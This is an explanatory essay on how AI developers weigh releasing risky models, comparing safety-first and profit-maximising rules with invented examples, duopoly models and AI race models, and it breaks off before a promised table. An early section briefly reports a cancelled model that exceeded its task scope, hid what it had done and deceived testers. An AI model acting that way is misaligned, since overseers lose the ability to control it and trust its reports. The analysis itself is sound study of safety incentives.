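# How AI developers decide when to release risky systems: safety-first and return-maximising firms in competition

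## What choice does a developer face, and what can it aim at?

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and the "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training a top model takes a great deal of money, most of it spent before any customer pays. The developer earns the money back by releasing the model, which means letting other people use it. Release carries risks for people outside the company. The most capable models can help an attacker break into computer networks, and some researchers expect later ones to escape human control. "Catastrophe" here means very large harm that an AI system does to society, whether or not its developer survives it.

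While one developer tests a system, its rivals may release theirs and take its customers. A developer that hurries to prevent this may expose everyone to a danger that more testing would have found. The outcome depends partly on what each developer wants. A return-maximising developer picks the action with the highest expected profit, counting only the losses it bears itself. A safety-first developer picks the action with the lowest probability of a specified failure. Real developers mix the two aims, but the pure forms are easier to reason about.

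### The options

A developer with a finished model can release it now, test it longer, release it to a few users, use it only inside the company, or not release it at all. Most of these options have examples from 2026.

OpenAI took the first course when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it broadly, but with stronger protections against misuse, so a developer that chooses to release now can still use safeguards.

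Google combined more testing with a small release. On 30 September, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was giving the model first to a very limited group working on cyber defence, and planned to widen access once it judged the model robust. Less than two weeks later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic waited longer before a public release. It decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public model of the same class, with added safeguards, followed in less than three months.

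Governments sometimes influence release decisions. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to making it permanent.

At one extreme, a developer can decide not to release a system. OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it did so because the model did not stay reliably within the scope of its task, did not always disclose what it had done, and deceived more often than its predecessor. OpenAI still kept the model as a line of research, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), so the distinction between "do not release"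 and "use internally" is blurry.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future top models for internal use, or even to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This view has some support. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, and *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) notes that even pre-release testing exposes the testers to a model whose dangers nobody has measured yet.

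A company's aim is hard to infer from its choice, because a safety-first developer and a return-maximiser could both choose a small release. Such a release may protect the public, but Xataka notes that it also protects a competitive lead, since rivals get fewer chances to copy the model.

### Maximising expected returns

The return-maximiser's method is a special case of expected utility theory in which utility is the firm's own profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". For each action, the developer multiplies the profit in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

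In an invented example, a release earns 12 on average if all goes well, but there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that costs the developer 88 in lost business and compensation. Expected profit is 0.98 × 12 − 0.02 × 88 = 10, so releasing looks good. The same catastrophe also does harm worth 10,000 to everybody else. The expected harm to them is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, twenty times the expected profit, but it is not part of the developer's calculation. Economists call this an external harm, meaning a cost that falls on outsiders and that the firm does not pay. The part of the harm that the developer does have to pay for is its liability.

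Häggström illustrates the moral side of this choice with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model has asked very few, if any, of the people it puts at risk.

Counting everyone's losses would in principle correct the calculation, but decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but, because of this disagreement, does not treat it as decisive. This is one reason to consider rules based on the probability itself.

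### Minimising the probability of disaster

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1952 was writing about investors. Roy had little patience with expected utility as practical advice: a man seeking guidance, he wrote, "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". His investor instead fixes a disaster level d, an outcome below which things go badly wrong, and chooses whatever makes it least likely that the result X falls below it:

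minimise Pr(X < d)

The investor may not know this probability, but may have estimates of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results scatter around the mean. Roy's answer was to pick the option with the highest ratio

(μ − d) / σ

Roy's ratio is the distance between the average result, μ, and the disaster level, d, measured in standard deviations. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) explains why it works using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a result can land far from its mean and holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If d is below μ, the probability of disaster is at most 1 divided by the square of Roy's ratio, so a higher ratio puts a lower ceiling on the risk.

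Suppose one plan has a mean profit of 20 and a standard deviation of 16, another has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 8, and any loss counts as a disaster (d = 0). The ratios of mean to standard deviation are 1.25 and 1.75, so Roy's investor takes the second plan and gives up 6 in expected profit. Chebyshev's ceilings on the probability of disaster are 64% and 33%, which are loose. If profits are normally distributed, the actual probabilities are about 11% and 4%.

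For normal distributions, and for any other family whose members differ only in their centre and spread, the option with the highest ratio also has the lowest probability of disaster. Outside such families the ratio can mislead. Pav gives the example of an investment with a ratio of 0.1, to which he adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a large bonus. The bonus can't leave anyone worse off, but the ratio drops to 0.0995 because the bonus adds more to the standard deviation than to the mean. AI catastrophes are rare and extreme, so a normal distribution describes them poorly. A developer worried about them has to estimate their probability directly, because the mean and standard deviation of its profits will be little help.

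The ratio is also perverse when the mean lies below d, because more scatter then raises it. In that case only an above-average return can bring the investor up to d. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) finds the same preference for risk in a related model, among people whose wealth is already below the survival level.

Pav notes that Roy's rule does not control how severe the worst losses are, because it sorts outcomes into only two categories. If d marks the point where harm becomes "very large", a catastrophe that kills ten thousand people counts the same as one that kills a billion, even if the developer estimates the probability directly.

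### Which disaster?

Roy was concerned with the investor's own economic survival, as *Comment* (2009) puts it. Carried over directly to an AI company, his rule would protect the company. That is a long way from what most people mean by AI safety, and a cautious developer could have any of these failures in mind:

- insolvency, when the firm's income does not cover its costs and the firm fails;
- own-system catastrophe, which the developer's own system causes;
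- industry catastrophe, which any developer's system causes, its own included.

The invented figures below describe a developer with one product and at least one rival. Profit is in arbitrary units, after subtracting the developer's own expected losses from a catastrophe.

| Action | Expected profit | Insolvency | Own-system catastrophe | Industry catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10% | 2% | 4% |
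| Test first | 7 | 20% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Never release | −5 | 100% | 0% | 3.5% |

A developer that maximises returns and one that minimises its risk of insolvency both release now, though their choices can differ in other cases. A developer that minimises the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe never releases, while one that minimises the chance of a catastrophe from any developer's system tests first. All but the return-maximiser could truthfully claim to put safety first.

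The insolvency column depends on fixed costs, which do not vary with how much the firm sells, such as training a model or renting committed computing capacity. The developer keeps paying these costs while it tests, and if it never releases the model, it has no income to cover them. The 100% figure would be too high for a company with other products on sale. OpenAI, for example, could drop GPT-6.1 Astra and keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

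If at most one catastrophe can happen, subtracting the developer's own risk from the industry's risk in the last column gives the risk from rivals. That risk is 2% if the developer releases now, 2.5% if it tests first and 3.5% if it never releases, because the example assumes that customers and money flow to less careful rivals when the developer holds back. Testing still lowers the industry's total risk, since it removes 1.5 points of the developer's own risk and adds only half a point from rivals. Leaving the market removes another half point but adds a full point from rivals, which leaves the total higher than testing does. With different assumptions about the rivals, leaving could give the lowest total risk.

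### Why a usable rule needs a cap or a ranking

Never releasing does best in the own-system column because a system that nobody uses cannot cause a catastrophe. Any release carries some risk, however good the tests, so a developer that cared only about minimising the probability of its own system causing a catastrophe would never release anything. Applied strictly, this standard would also rule out training models or using them internally. Häggström observes that nobody lives by such a standard, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. A developer therefore has to set its acceptable level of risk above zero.

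Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, supplied a rule with such a line. The decision-maker maximises expected return, but only among options whose probability of disaster stays within a fixed cap. *Safety First Programming* (Watts, Atwood and colleagues, 1989) works through an example in which a producer divides resources among six activities and counts any income below $95,000 as a failure. When the cap on the probability of failure is zero, the best plan has an expected income of $154,074. A cap of 10% raises this to $158,232, and a cap of 20% to $161,088. Lowering the cap from 10% to zero therefore reduces the producer's expected income by less than 3%. In the invented table, by contrast, lowering the risk of own-system catastrophe from 0.5% to zero turns a profit of 7 into a loss of 5.

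When Telser's rule is applied to the table, a developer that caps the risk of own-system catastrophe at 1% tests first, and one that caps it at 3% releases now. If the developer with the 1% cap also caps its insolvency risk at 15%, no action in the table meets both caps, and the rule gives no answer. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, addresses this problem for farmers who have no safe enough technique by ranking their aims. The farmer treats all options within the risk cap as equally safe and chooses the one with the highest expected profit. If no option is within the cap, the farmer chooses the least risky one. A developer can extend this ranking to several kinds of failure. If it puts the 1% cap on own-system catastrophe first and the insolvency cap second, it rules out releasing now. Neither remaining action meets the insolvency cap,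 so the developer tests first, which carries a 20% risk of insolvency compared with 100% for the other action.

Arzac has a more basic objection to caps. Under a fixed cap no gain, however large, can compensate for the slightest excess of risk. A system with a 1.01% risk fails where one with 0.99% passes, even if the first would earn a hundred times as much. This conflicts with the axioms of expected utility theory. His alternative is a fixed penalty for disaster, which the decision-maker multiplies by its probability and subtracts from the expected return. (Levy and Levy's later mixture, which *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) describes, is similar in spirit: a weighted average of expected utility and the probability of avoiding disaster.)

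With a penalty on catastrophe from its own system, the developer in the table releases now if the penalty is below 200, tests first between 200 and 2,400, and never releases above 2,400. If the penalty is on industry catastrophe instead, the developer switches from releasing to testing at 300. No penalty, however large, makes it stay out of the market, because staying out brings less profit and more risk than testing. The penalty is more flexible than the cap, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalise catastrophe. A cap is easier to state and check, which may be why people choose one.

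Any cap on risk must also specify the period it covers. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2% for AI development as a whole. If developers instead allowed themselves 2% for each release, the chance of having avoided extinction after 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Because risk accumulates in this way, many models of AI risk use a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Five such releases a year would mean a hazard rate of nearly 10% a year.

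### When rivals choose too

The table holds the rivals' behaviour fixed, but real rivals will change theirs. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, a firm's best response is the action that best serves its aim, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each firm, in which every action is a best response to the rest, so no firm can do better by changing only its own action.

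A developer's best response depends on its aim as well as on its rivals. In the table, the developer that minimises industry catastrophe tests first because its rivals carry on whatever it does. If they all stopped, the 3.5% in the bottom row would fall to zero and its best response would be never to release. If the only two developers in the market both had this aim, they could therefore both stay out in equilibrium, because neither could get the risk below zero. That equilibrium disappears if a return-maximiser replaces one of them, because on figures like these it would rather earn 10 than lose 5.

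## Why can large fixed costs make a cautious firm less safe?

In the table above, testing first made a catastrophe less likely but doubled the developer's risk of insolvency. When fixed costs are large, even a firm that cares only about staying solvent can end up more likely to fail, in competition with a return-maximiser, than if it had maximised its own expected profit. This can happen even though the firm is free to pick whatever makes insolvency least likely. Until the argument returns to AI developers, "caution" means caution about insolvency.

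### Fixed costs and the choice of output

Once a return-maximiser has decided to produce, its fixed cost doesn't affect how much it produces. Suppose a firm expects to earn 10, 16 or 12 before fixed costs from a small, medium or large output. A fixed cost of 3 leaves 7, 13 and 9, and a fixed cost of 9 leaves 1, 7 and 3. Medium output earns the most in both cases, because subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order. With a fixed cost of 20, every option loses money, and the firm would close if that let it avoid the cost. If it has already spent the money, medium output still loses the least.

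A safety-first firm wants the output most likely to cover its fixed cost, and a higher fixed cost can change which output that is. Suppose a small output brings in between 2 and 6 before fixed costs, and a large output between −4 and 16, with every value in each range equally likely. If the fixed cost is 1, the small output never makes a loss and the large one does so 25% of the time, so the firm chooses the small output. If the fixed cost rises to 5 and the ranges stay the same, the small output makes a loss 75% of the time and the large one 45%, so the firm switches to the large output.

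Economists have compared safety-first and return-maximising firms since at least 1971, when Day, Aigner and Smith published *Safety Margins and Profit Maximization in the Theory of the Firm*. Fixed costs can change a firm's output even if it is merely averse to risk and doesn't follow a strict safety-first rule, because a bad year does more harm when the firm has less money left after paying those costs.

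### One cautious firm and one return-maximiser

*Safety margins versus profit maximization* (Vetter, 2018) analyses a market with two firms and uncertain demand. The cautious firm minimises its probability of making a loss, while its otherwise identical rival maximises expected profits. Caution can lower the firm's chance of a loss when fixed costs are small, but when they are large, its chance of a loss is higher than if it had maximised expected profits too. In both cases, the rival earns higher profits and is more likely to survive.

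A simple invented example has the same pattern. Two firms decide how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. Call their outputs q₁ and q₂. The more they produce between them, the lower the price. After subtracting the cost of making it, each unit earns

A + ε − q₁ − q₂

where A is the normal strength of demand and ε is a random shock that averages zero. Firm 1 multiplies this margin by its output and pays a fixed cost F, so its profit is

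(A + ε − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ − F

Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who analysed it in 1838.

A return-maximiser can ignore the shock because it averages zero. Its expected profit is highest when q₁ = (A − q₂)/2, so it produces less when its rival produces more. The fixed cost F does not affect this choice. If both firms maximise returns, each produces A/3.

A safety-first firm makes a loss whenever its margin on each unit is smaller than F/q₁, its fixed cost per unit. That happens when the shock ε is below

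F/q₁ + q₁ + q₂ − A

The firm wants this threshold as low as possible, so that only a very bad shock causes a loss. Producing more spreads the fixed cost over more units, which shrinks the first term, but it also lowers the price, the second term. The two effects balance at q₁ = √F. The safety-first firm's output therefore rises with its fixed cost and doesn't depend on what the rival does. A return-maximising rival responds by producing (A − √F)/2.

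Now let A be 12 and let the shock be equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for firm 1.

| Fixed cost | Aims | Outputs | Expected profits | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both maximise returns | 4 and 4 | 15 and 15 | 18.75% and 18.75% |
| 1 | Firm 1 safety-first | 1 and 5.5 | 4.5 and 29.25 | 12.5% and 5.7% |
| 1 | Both safety-first | 1 and 1 | 9 and 9 | 0% and 0% |
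| 9 | Both maximise returns | 4 and 4 | 7 and 7 | 35.4% and 35.4% |
| 9 | Firm 1 safety-first | 3 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 11.25 | 37.5% and 29.2% |
| 9 | Both safety-first | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 | 25% and 25% |

With a fixed cost of 1, caution makes firm 1 safer but loses it most of its profit. With a fixed cost of 9, caution still lowers firm 1's profit, and it also makes a loss slightly more likely.

The rival's expansion causes the reversal. If the rival had kept its output at 4, caution would have lowered firm 1's chance of a loss from 35.4% to 33.3%. Instead, the rival raises its output to 4.5 because it can profit by serving customers firm 1 has left unserved. This lowers the price and adds 4.2 percentage points to firm 1's chance of a loss.

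The rival expands in the low-cost case too, and by more. The cases differ in the size of firm 1's own cut in output, d = A/3 − √F. If the rival's output stayed the same, the cut would lower firm 1's loss threshold by 3d²/A, but the rival's response raises the threshold by d/2. Halving the cut therefore halves the harm but leaves only a quarter of the benefit, so small cuts backfire and large ones help. A firm with large fixed costs makes only a small cut because it needs the sales. In the example, caution backfires when F is between A²/36 and A²/9, or between 4 and 16. Two return-maximisers would each expect to earn 16 before fixed costs, so caution starts to backfire when the fixed cost reaches a quarter of that.

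The reversal is small, however. In the worst case in this example, a fixed cost of 9, the cautious firm's risk rises by only 2.1 points. The rival gains much more, with its safety improving by more than 6 points and its expected profit rising by 4.25.

Firm 1 can't fix the problem by changing its output without first convincing its rival that it will. If the rival still produced 4.5, going back up to 4 would raise firm 1's chance of a loss to 39.6%. A safety-first firm that could commit to an output before its rival chose would produce √(2F), or about 4.2, which is more than a return-maximiser would produce. Its risk would then be just below 35.4%. With this ability to commit, caution can never backfire in the example, because the firm could always commit to A/3 and get the ordinary result.

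When the fixed cost is 9, two cautious firms are safer than two return-maximisers and also earn more, because they keep the price up. But a return-maximiser has no reason to match a cautious rival, since it can earn 11.25 by expanding and only 9 by matching.

### Reserves, losses and the source of the risk

So far a single loss has counted as failure, but a firm with cash reserves can survive some losses. In the example, each unit of cash cancels a unit of fixed cost. A firm with a fixed cost of 9 and reserves of 8 fails only if it earns less than 1 before fixed costs, so its best safety-first output is 1, the same as for a firm with a fixed cost of 1 and no reserves. Caution then makes the firm safer again. The effect of a fixed cost therefore depends on its size relative to the firm's reserves as well as its sales.

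Firms at the other extreme expect to lose money. If F is 25 and both firms have already committed to paying it, two return-maximisers each expect to lose 9, and each has a 68.75% chance of a loss. If one of them is replaced by a safety-first firm, that firm produces 5, more than a return-maximiser would, and its rival cuts output to 3.5. The cautious firm's chance of a loss falls to 62.5%, and the rival's rises to about 80%. The rival loses its advantage because the cautious firm now lowers its chance of a loss by selling more. Similarly, Andersen and Vetter (2015) found in *Pricing as a risky choice* that a monopolist trying to survive tends to take more risk as gains become less likely.

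The reversal also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, a bad shock lowers the margin on every unit, so a firm that sells more loses more from it. If the shock is instead a lump sum that does not depend on output, such as a fine or the cost of an equipment failure, the firm minimises its chance of a loss by maximising its expected profit. Safety-first and return-maximising firms then behave identically, so the reversal does not occur. *Predatory Pricing and the Value of Corporate Cash Holdings* (Lavrutich and Thijssen, 2021) models shocks to a firm's cash in roughly this way and finds that a firm without rivals is most likely to survive at the output that maximises its profit.

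### When firms compete on price

Many firms set a price and let customers decide how much to buy. For a single seller with linear demand, the algebra of the example still applies, and the safest price is the unit cost plus √F. A rise in unit costs therefore raises the price by the same amount, whereas a return-maximising monopolist would pass on only half. Andersen and Vetter also report this one-for-one relationship and note that it resembles mark-up pricing, in which a firm adds a margin to its costs.

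Ravid (1987), in *Safety First, Bankruptcy, and the Pricing and Investment Decisions of the Firm*, studied a firm that keeps its probability of bankruptcy below a cap. If demand is elastic, meaning that a price cut increases revenue, the cap leads the firm to charge less than it otherwise would.

When there are two sellers, a rival responds differently to a low price than to a low output. Suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm's sales are 12 plus the shock, minus its own price, plus half of its rival's price, with both prices measured above unit cost. Two return-maximisers each charge 8 and earn 64 before fixed costs. Now let the fixed cost be 36, which is the same share of 64 as 9 was of 16. If one firm is safety-first, it charges 6 and its rival cuts its own price to 7.5. The cautious firm's chance of a loss falls from 20.8% to 18.75%, whereas caution raised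 that chance at the same relative fixed cost when the firms chose output. The rival's chance of a loss rises to 27.5%, and its expected profit falls from 28 to 20.25.

Caution can still backfire under price competition, because the rival's price cut takes away some customers. In this version, it backfires only when the fixed cost is above 49, about three-quarters of earnings before fixed costs. It backfires over a wider range of fixed costs when customers see the products as close substitutes. The effect of large fixed costs is therefore weaker when firms set prices, and the rival no longer always gains.

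### Rivals that want the cautious firm to fail

The rival in the example responds only to current market conditions. A rival with plenty of cash may compete more aggressively, because it would have the market to itself if the cautious firm failed.

Lavrutich and Thijssen analyse two competing firms that each maximise the expected value of future dividends, the payments to their owners. One goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero, while the other, richer firm does not face this risk. The rich firm produces more than the ordinary Cournot amount. This lowers its own profit in the short term but slows the rate at which the poor firm builds up cash, so a run of bad luck is more likely to bankrupt it. The poor firm responds by holding back dividends until it has a larger reserve. More volatile cash flows encourage the rich firm to compete more aggressively, which further increases the poor firm's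 risk.

Lavrutich and Thijssen show that random shocks are enough to make this kind of predation rational even when neither firm has secrets. Economists used to doubt this, arguing that if both firms knew each other's position, the poor firm would know that the price cuts were temporary and nobody would start a price war. Such predation requires at least one firm to be short of cash. If neither is, both produce the ordinary Cournot amounts.

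As a rough illustration, take the quantity example with a fixed cost of 9. If the rival produces 5.5 instead of its usual 4.5 while the cautious firm produces 3, the rival gives up 1 in expected profit and raises the cautious firm's chance of a loss from 37.5% to 45.8%. As a monopolist, the rival would expect to earn 27 instead of 11.25. If a loss puts the cautious firm out of business for even one period, the extra 8.3 percentage points are worth about 1.3 to the rival, which is more than the 1 it gives up.

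In *Nash equilibria for dividend distribution with competition* (2023), either firm can default, and the survivor becomes a monopolist with higher profits. Each firm therefore stands to gain from outlasting the other, which makes cash more valuable to it than it would be without a rival.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, describes a related strategy he calls "spiteful". A firm with market power can depart from profit maximisation in a way that hurts itself a little and its competitors more. This lowers its own chance of survival but leaves it more likely to survive than they are. In the quantity example with a fixed cost of 9, a firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 pushes its rival's output down to 3.5. Its own chance of a loss rises slightly, from 35.4% to 35.8%, while the rival's rises to 42.3%. A firm that cautiously cuts its output has the opposite effect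 on its rival, which gains customers and becomes less likely to make a loss.

### Do return-maximisers survive in the long run?

The duopoly examples cover only one period, and a firm's habits might matter more over decades. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits, so economists can assume the survivors do. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

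In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a stock of cash. Random earnings add to it or drain it, payments to the owners reduce it, and the firm fails when the cash runs out. A return-maximising firm maximises the expected value of these payments, with later payments counting for less. Holding more cash protects the firm against losses but delays payments to the owners. Above a certain level, called b*, the extra protection isn't worth the delay. The firm therefore pays out nothing while its cash is below b* and pays out any cash above b*, so its cash never grows beyond that level. Each time its cash returns to b*, there is some chance that a string of losses will wipe it out before it gets back, so over an unlimited time the firm is certain to fail.

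A firm that pays its owners less can escape this fate. Suppose its earnings average m a year with variance s, it pays out a steady w, and it starts with cash y. If m is greater than w, the probability that it never fails is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

For example, with m = 2, s = 4, w = 1 and y = 4, the firm has an 86% chance of surviving forever. Starting with twice as much cash raises this to 98%. If it pays out 2 or more a year, it will fail eventually.

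A firm that is certain to fail eventually may still last a long time. Dutta and Radner's formulas also give the expected lifetime of a return-maximiser that can't choose how risky its earnings are. If a firm has the same earnings, with an average of 2 and a variance of 4, and its owners discount the future at 20% a year, it keeps at most about 4.2 in cash and lasts 30 years on average from that level. If they discount at 5% a year, it keeps at most about 7.1 and lasts roughly 620 years. Eventual failure is therefore a serious concern mainly for the firm with impatient owners.

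When a firm can choose how risky its projects are, aiming for survival and aiming for returns sometimes lead to the same action. Dutta and Radner show that a firm that aims only to survive pays out nothing and chooses the projects with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance (Roy's ratio uses the standard deviation instead). A return-maximiser with almost no cash left makes the same choices, because it must survive to pay anyone later. As its cash approaches b*, it moves to the projects with the highest average earnings, whatever their risk.

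In Dutta and Radner's model, investors deny cautious firms funding only if the best business opportunities are so plentiful that every funded firm has to offer the maximum possible return. Otherwise, an unusually productive firm can pay investors the market rate and use what is left to build a reserve. Most of the firms that survive for a long time will then be ones that did not maximise profits.

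This result has limits. The firms in the main model compete for investors, not for customers. Dutta and Radner looked briefly at competition for customers and found no general rule for whether return-maximisers would outlast the others or fail. Easy refinancing also keeps a return-maximiser going, at least until its investors stop rescuing it. Shareholders may also replace a manager who hoards too much cash. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, find that market selection favours profit-maximising firms, so it is still an open question which firms survive in the long run.

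A firm can also survive without leading the market. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which survival-seekers come to outnumber return-maximisers, but the few return-maximisers left hold most of the wealth.

People who run firms may not follow either rule exactly. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), volunteers drew earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. When the most profitable policy also gave a good chance of survival, they moved decisively towards it. When profit and survival conflicted, they held more cash than was best for their expected earnings, and kept doing so as the experiment went on.

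This is consistent with Vetter's result because the two kinds of caution are different. Dutta and Radner's cautious firm withholds money from its owners, which gives a competitor no new customers, while Vetter's changes its market behaviour, which a competitor can exploit. A firm worried about insolvency would do well to try withholding money from its owners before changing its market behaviour.

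### What this means for AI developers

An AI developer that restricts or delays a release is usually worried about misuse or catastrophe, so it has no reason to stop cutting sales at the level that is safest for its finances. This can make the problem much worse than it was for Vetter's cautious firm. In the quantity example, suppose the developer halves its output from 4 to 2 and a return-maximising rival expands to 5. The developer's chance of a loss still falls from 18.75% to 12.5% if its fixed cost is 1, but it rises from 35.4% to 45.8% if its fixed cost is 9. The rival's expansion accounts for 8.3 percentage points of that 10.4-point rise.

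Several things could weaken the effect for a real developer. Its rival may not have enough computing capacity to serve many more customers at short notice. The developer may have cash or patient investors. It could also have chosen a smaller fixed cost by training a cheaper model. Ravid finds that a cap on the risk of bankruptcy reduces a firm's investment when its production costs are certain, which suggests that a developer worried about insolvency would spend less in the first place. The pressure to sell is harder to avoid once the developer has spent the money.

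A developer that puts its own solvency first could even spread a dangerous system more widely. If it competes on price, it may be most likely to stay solvent by selling cheaply to as many people as possible. If it expects to lose money, selling more than a return-maximiser would may give it the best chance of avoiding insolvency.

The risk of insolvency and the risk of catastrophe can also move in opposite directions. With a fixed cost of 9, the cautious firm cuts its output by one unit and the rival adds half a unit, so total output falls even though the cautious firm is more likely to become insolvent. If every unit carried the same risk of catastrophe, that risk would fall. It would rise only if the rival's units were more than twice as dangerous as the cautious firm's. The same threshold applies if the cautious firm goes bankrupt, because the rival then replaces half of its lost output.

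However, catastrophe risk may depend very little on the number of units sold. A single copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the total risk would then depend mainly on whether and when the rival releases its own system.

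## How does a rival change when a return-maximising developer releases?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and later researchers have often extended the model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking fewer precautions therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures how much the team minds losing. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then chooses s = μ/(en),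 or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, the probability of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e is 0.5 instead, two teams both choose complete safety.

Knowing more about a rival can raise the risk. If the two teams with e = 1 learn each other's capabilities, the probability of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. In this version the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They find that if a small lead is enough to decide the race, the risk is higher when competitors know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, and that otherwise it is lower.

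These teams choose how careful to be, and the race ends when one of them builds the first AI. A developer with a finished model must instead choose when to release it, and its rival may still be selling a competing model years later. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice in *AI Safety and Competition* for firms that maximise their expected profit after paying for their own liability.

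### The decision without a rival

The model has two periods. A developer can release its system in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it. The system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market, and all other amounts are in units of one period's profit. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. The developer then pays its liability, L, and withdraws the system, which stops the harm.

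A test never fails a safe system, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β, the test's accuracy. If a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe before testing (λ) and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, a system that passes has about a 5% chance of being unsafe. The last parameter, δ, is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits, so the two count equally when δ is 1.

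A developer that releases at once expects to earn

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

and one that tests first, then releases if the result is clean, expects

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

If both figures are negative, the developer never releases. Otherwise it takes the higher one.

For example, let λ be 0.2, L be 5 and δ be 1. Releasing at once brings 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, and a perfect test would raise this to 0.8. In general, testing gives up a period of sales worth 0.8 on average and saves β × 1 in expected liability, so the developer tests first only if the test catches more than 80% of unsafe systems. With a worse test, it would run much of the same risk a period later and have earned nothing in the meantime. Choi and colleagues show that when β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half here, the test never affects the decision, and the developer either releases at once or never does, whatever the risk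 and the liability.

Much depends on what the developer would expect to earn from a single period on the market without a test:

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

In the example, Es is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If L were 3 instead of 5, Es would be +0.2, and the developer would release at once even if it had no competitors. A developer that releases a dangerous system early may therefore be responding to low liability rather than to a race. To isolate the effect of competition, Choi and colleagues focus on cases where Es is negative.

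### Adding a rival

Suppose a second, identical developer faces the same choice. When both firms are on the market, they split it equally, so each earns 1/2 per period if its system is safe and pays L/2 if it is unsafe. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market in the second period, and a rival that releases late gets 1 − k. The first-mover advantage is k − 1/2.

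Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an AI developer might have such an advantage. Early users supply data that improves the model, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers who have fitted a system into their work find it hard to switch. They acknowledge that the benefit from user data may be weak, for instance where more data soon stops improving the model.

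The two systems may also share flaws. The correlation ρ is 0 if the safety of one system reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if both are always safe or unsafe together. The probability that both are safe is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both systems are safe with probability 72% and both are unsafe with probability 12%. Each firm has an 8% chance of being the only one with an unsafe system.

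Suppose the test is perfect, so a lone developer would certainly use it. If both firms test first, no unsafe system reaches the market. Each firm then expects to earn 0.44, of which 0.36 comes from sharing the market when both systems are safe and 0.08 from having the market to itself when only its own is safe. If both firms release early, each can also expect 0.44 from the second period, because the unsafe systems are off the market by then. But each loses 0.1 on average in the first period, its half of the expected loss of 0.2, which reduces its total to 0.34.

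Both firms would therefore earn more by waiting. Whether they wait depends on k. The figures below are one firm's expected profit in each situation.

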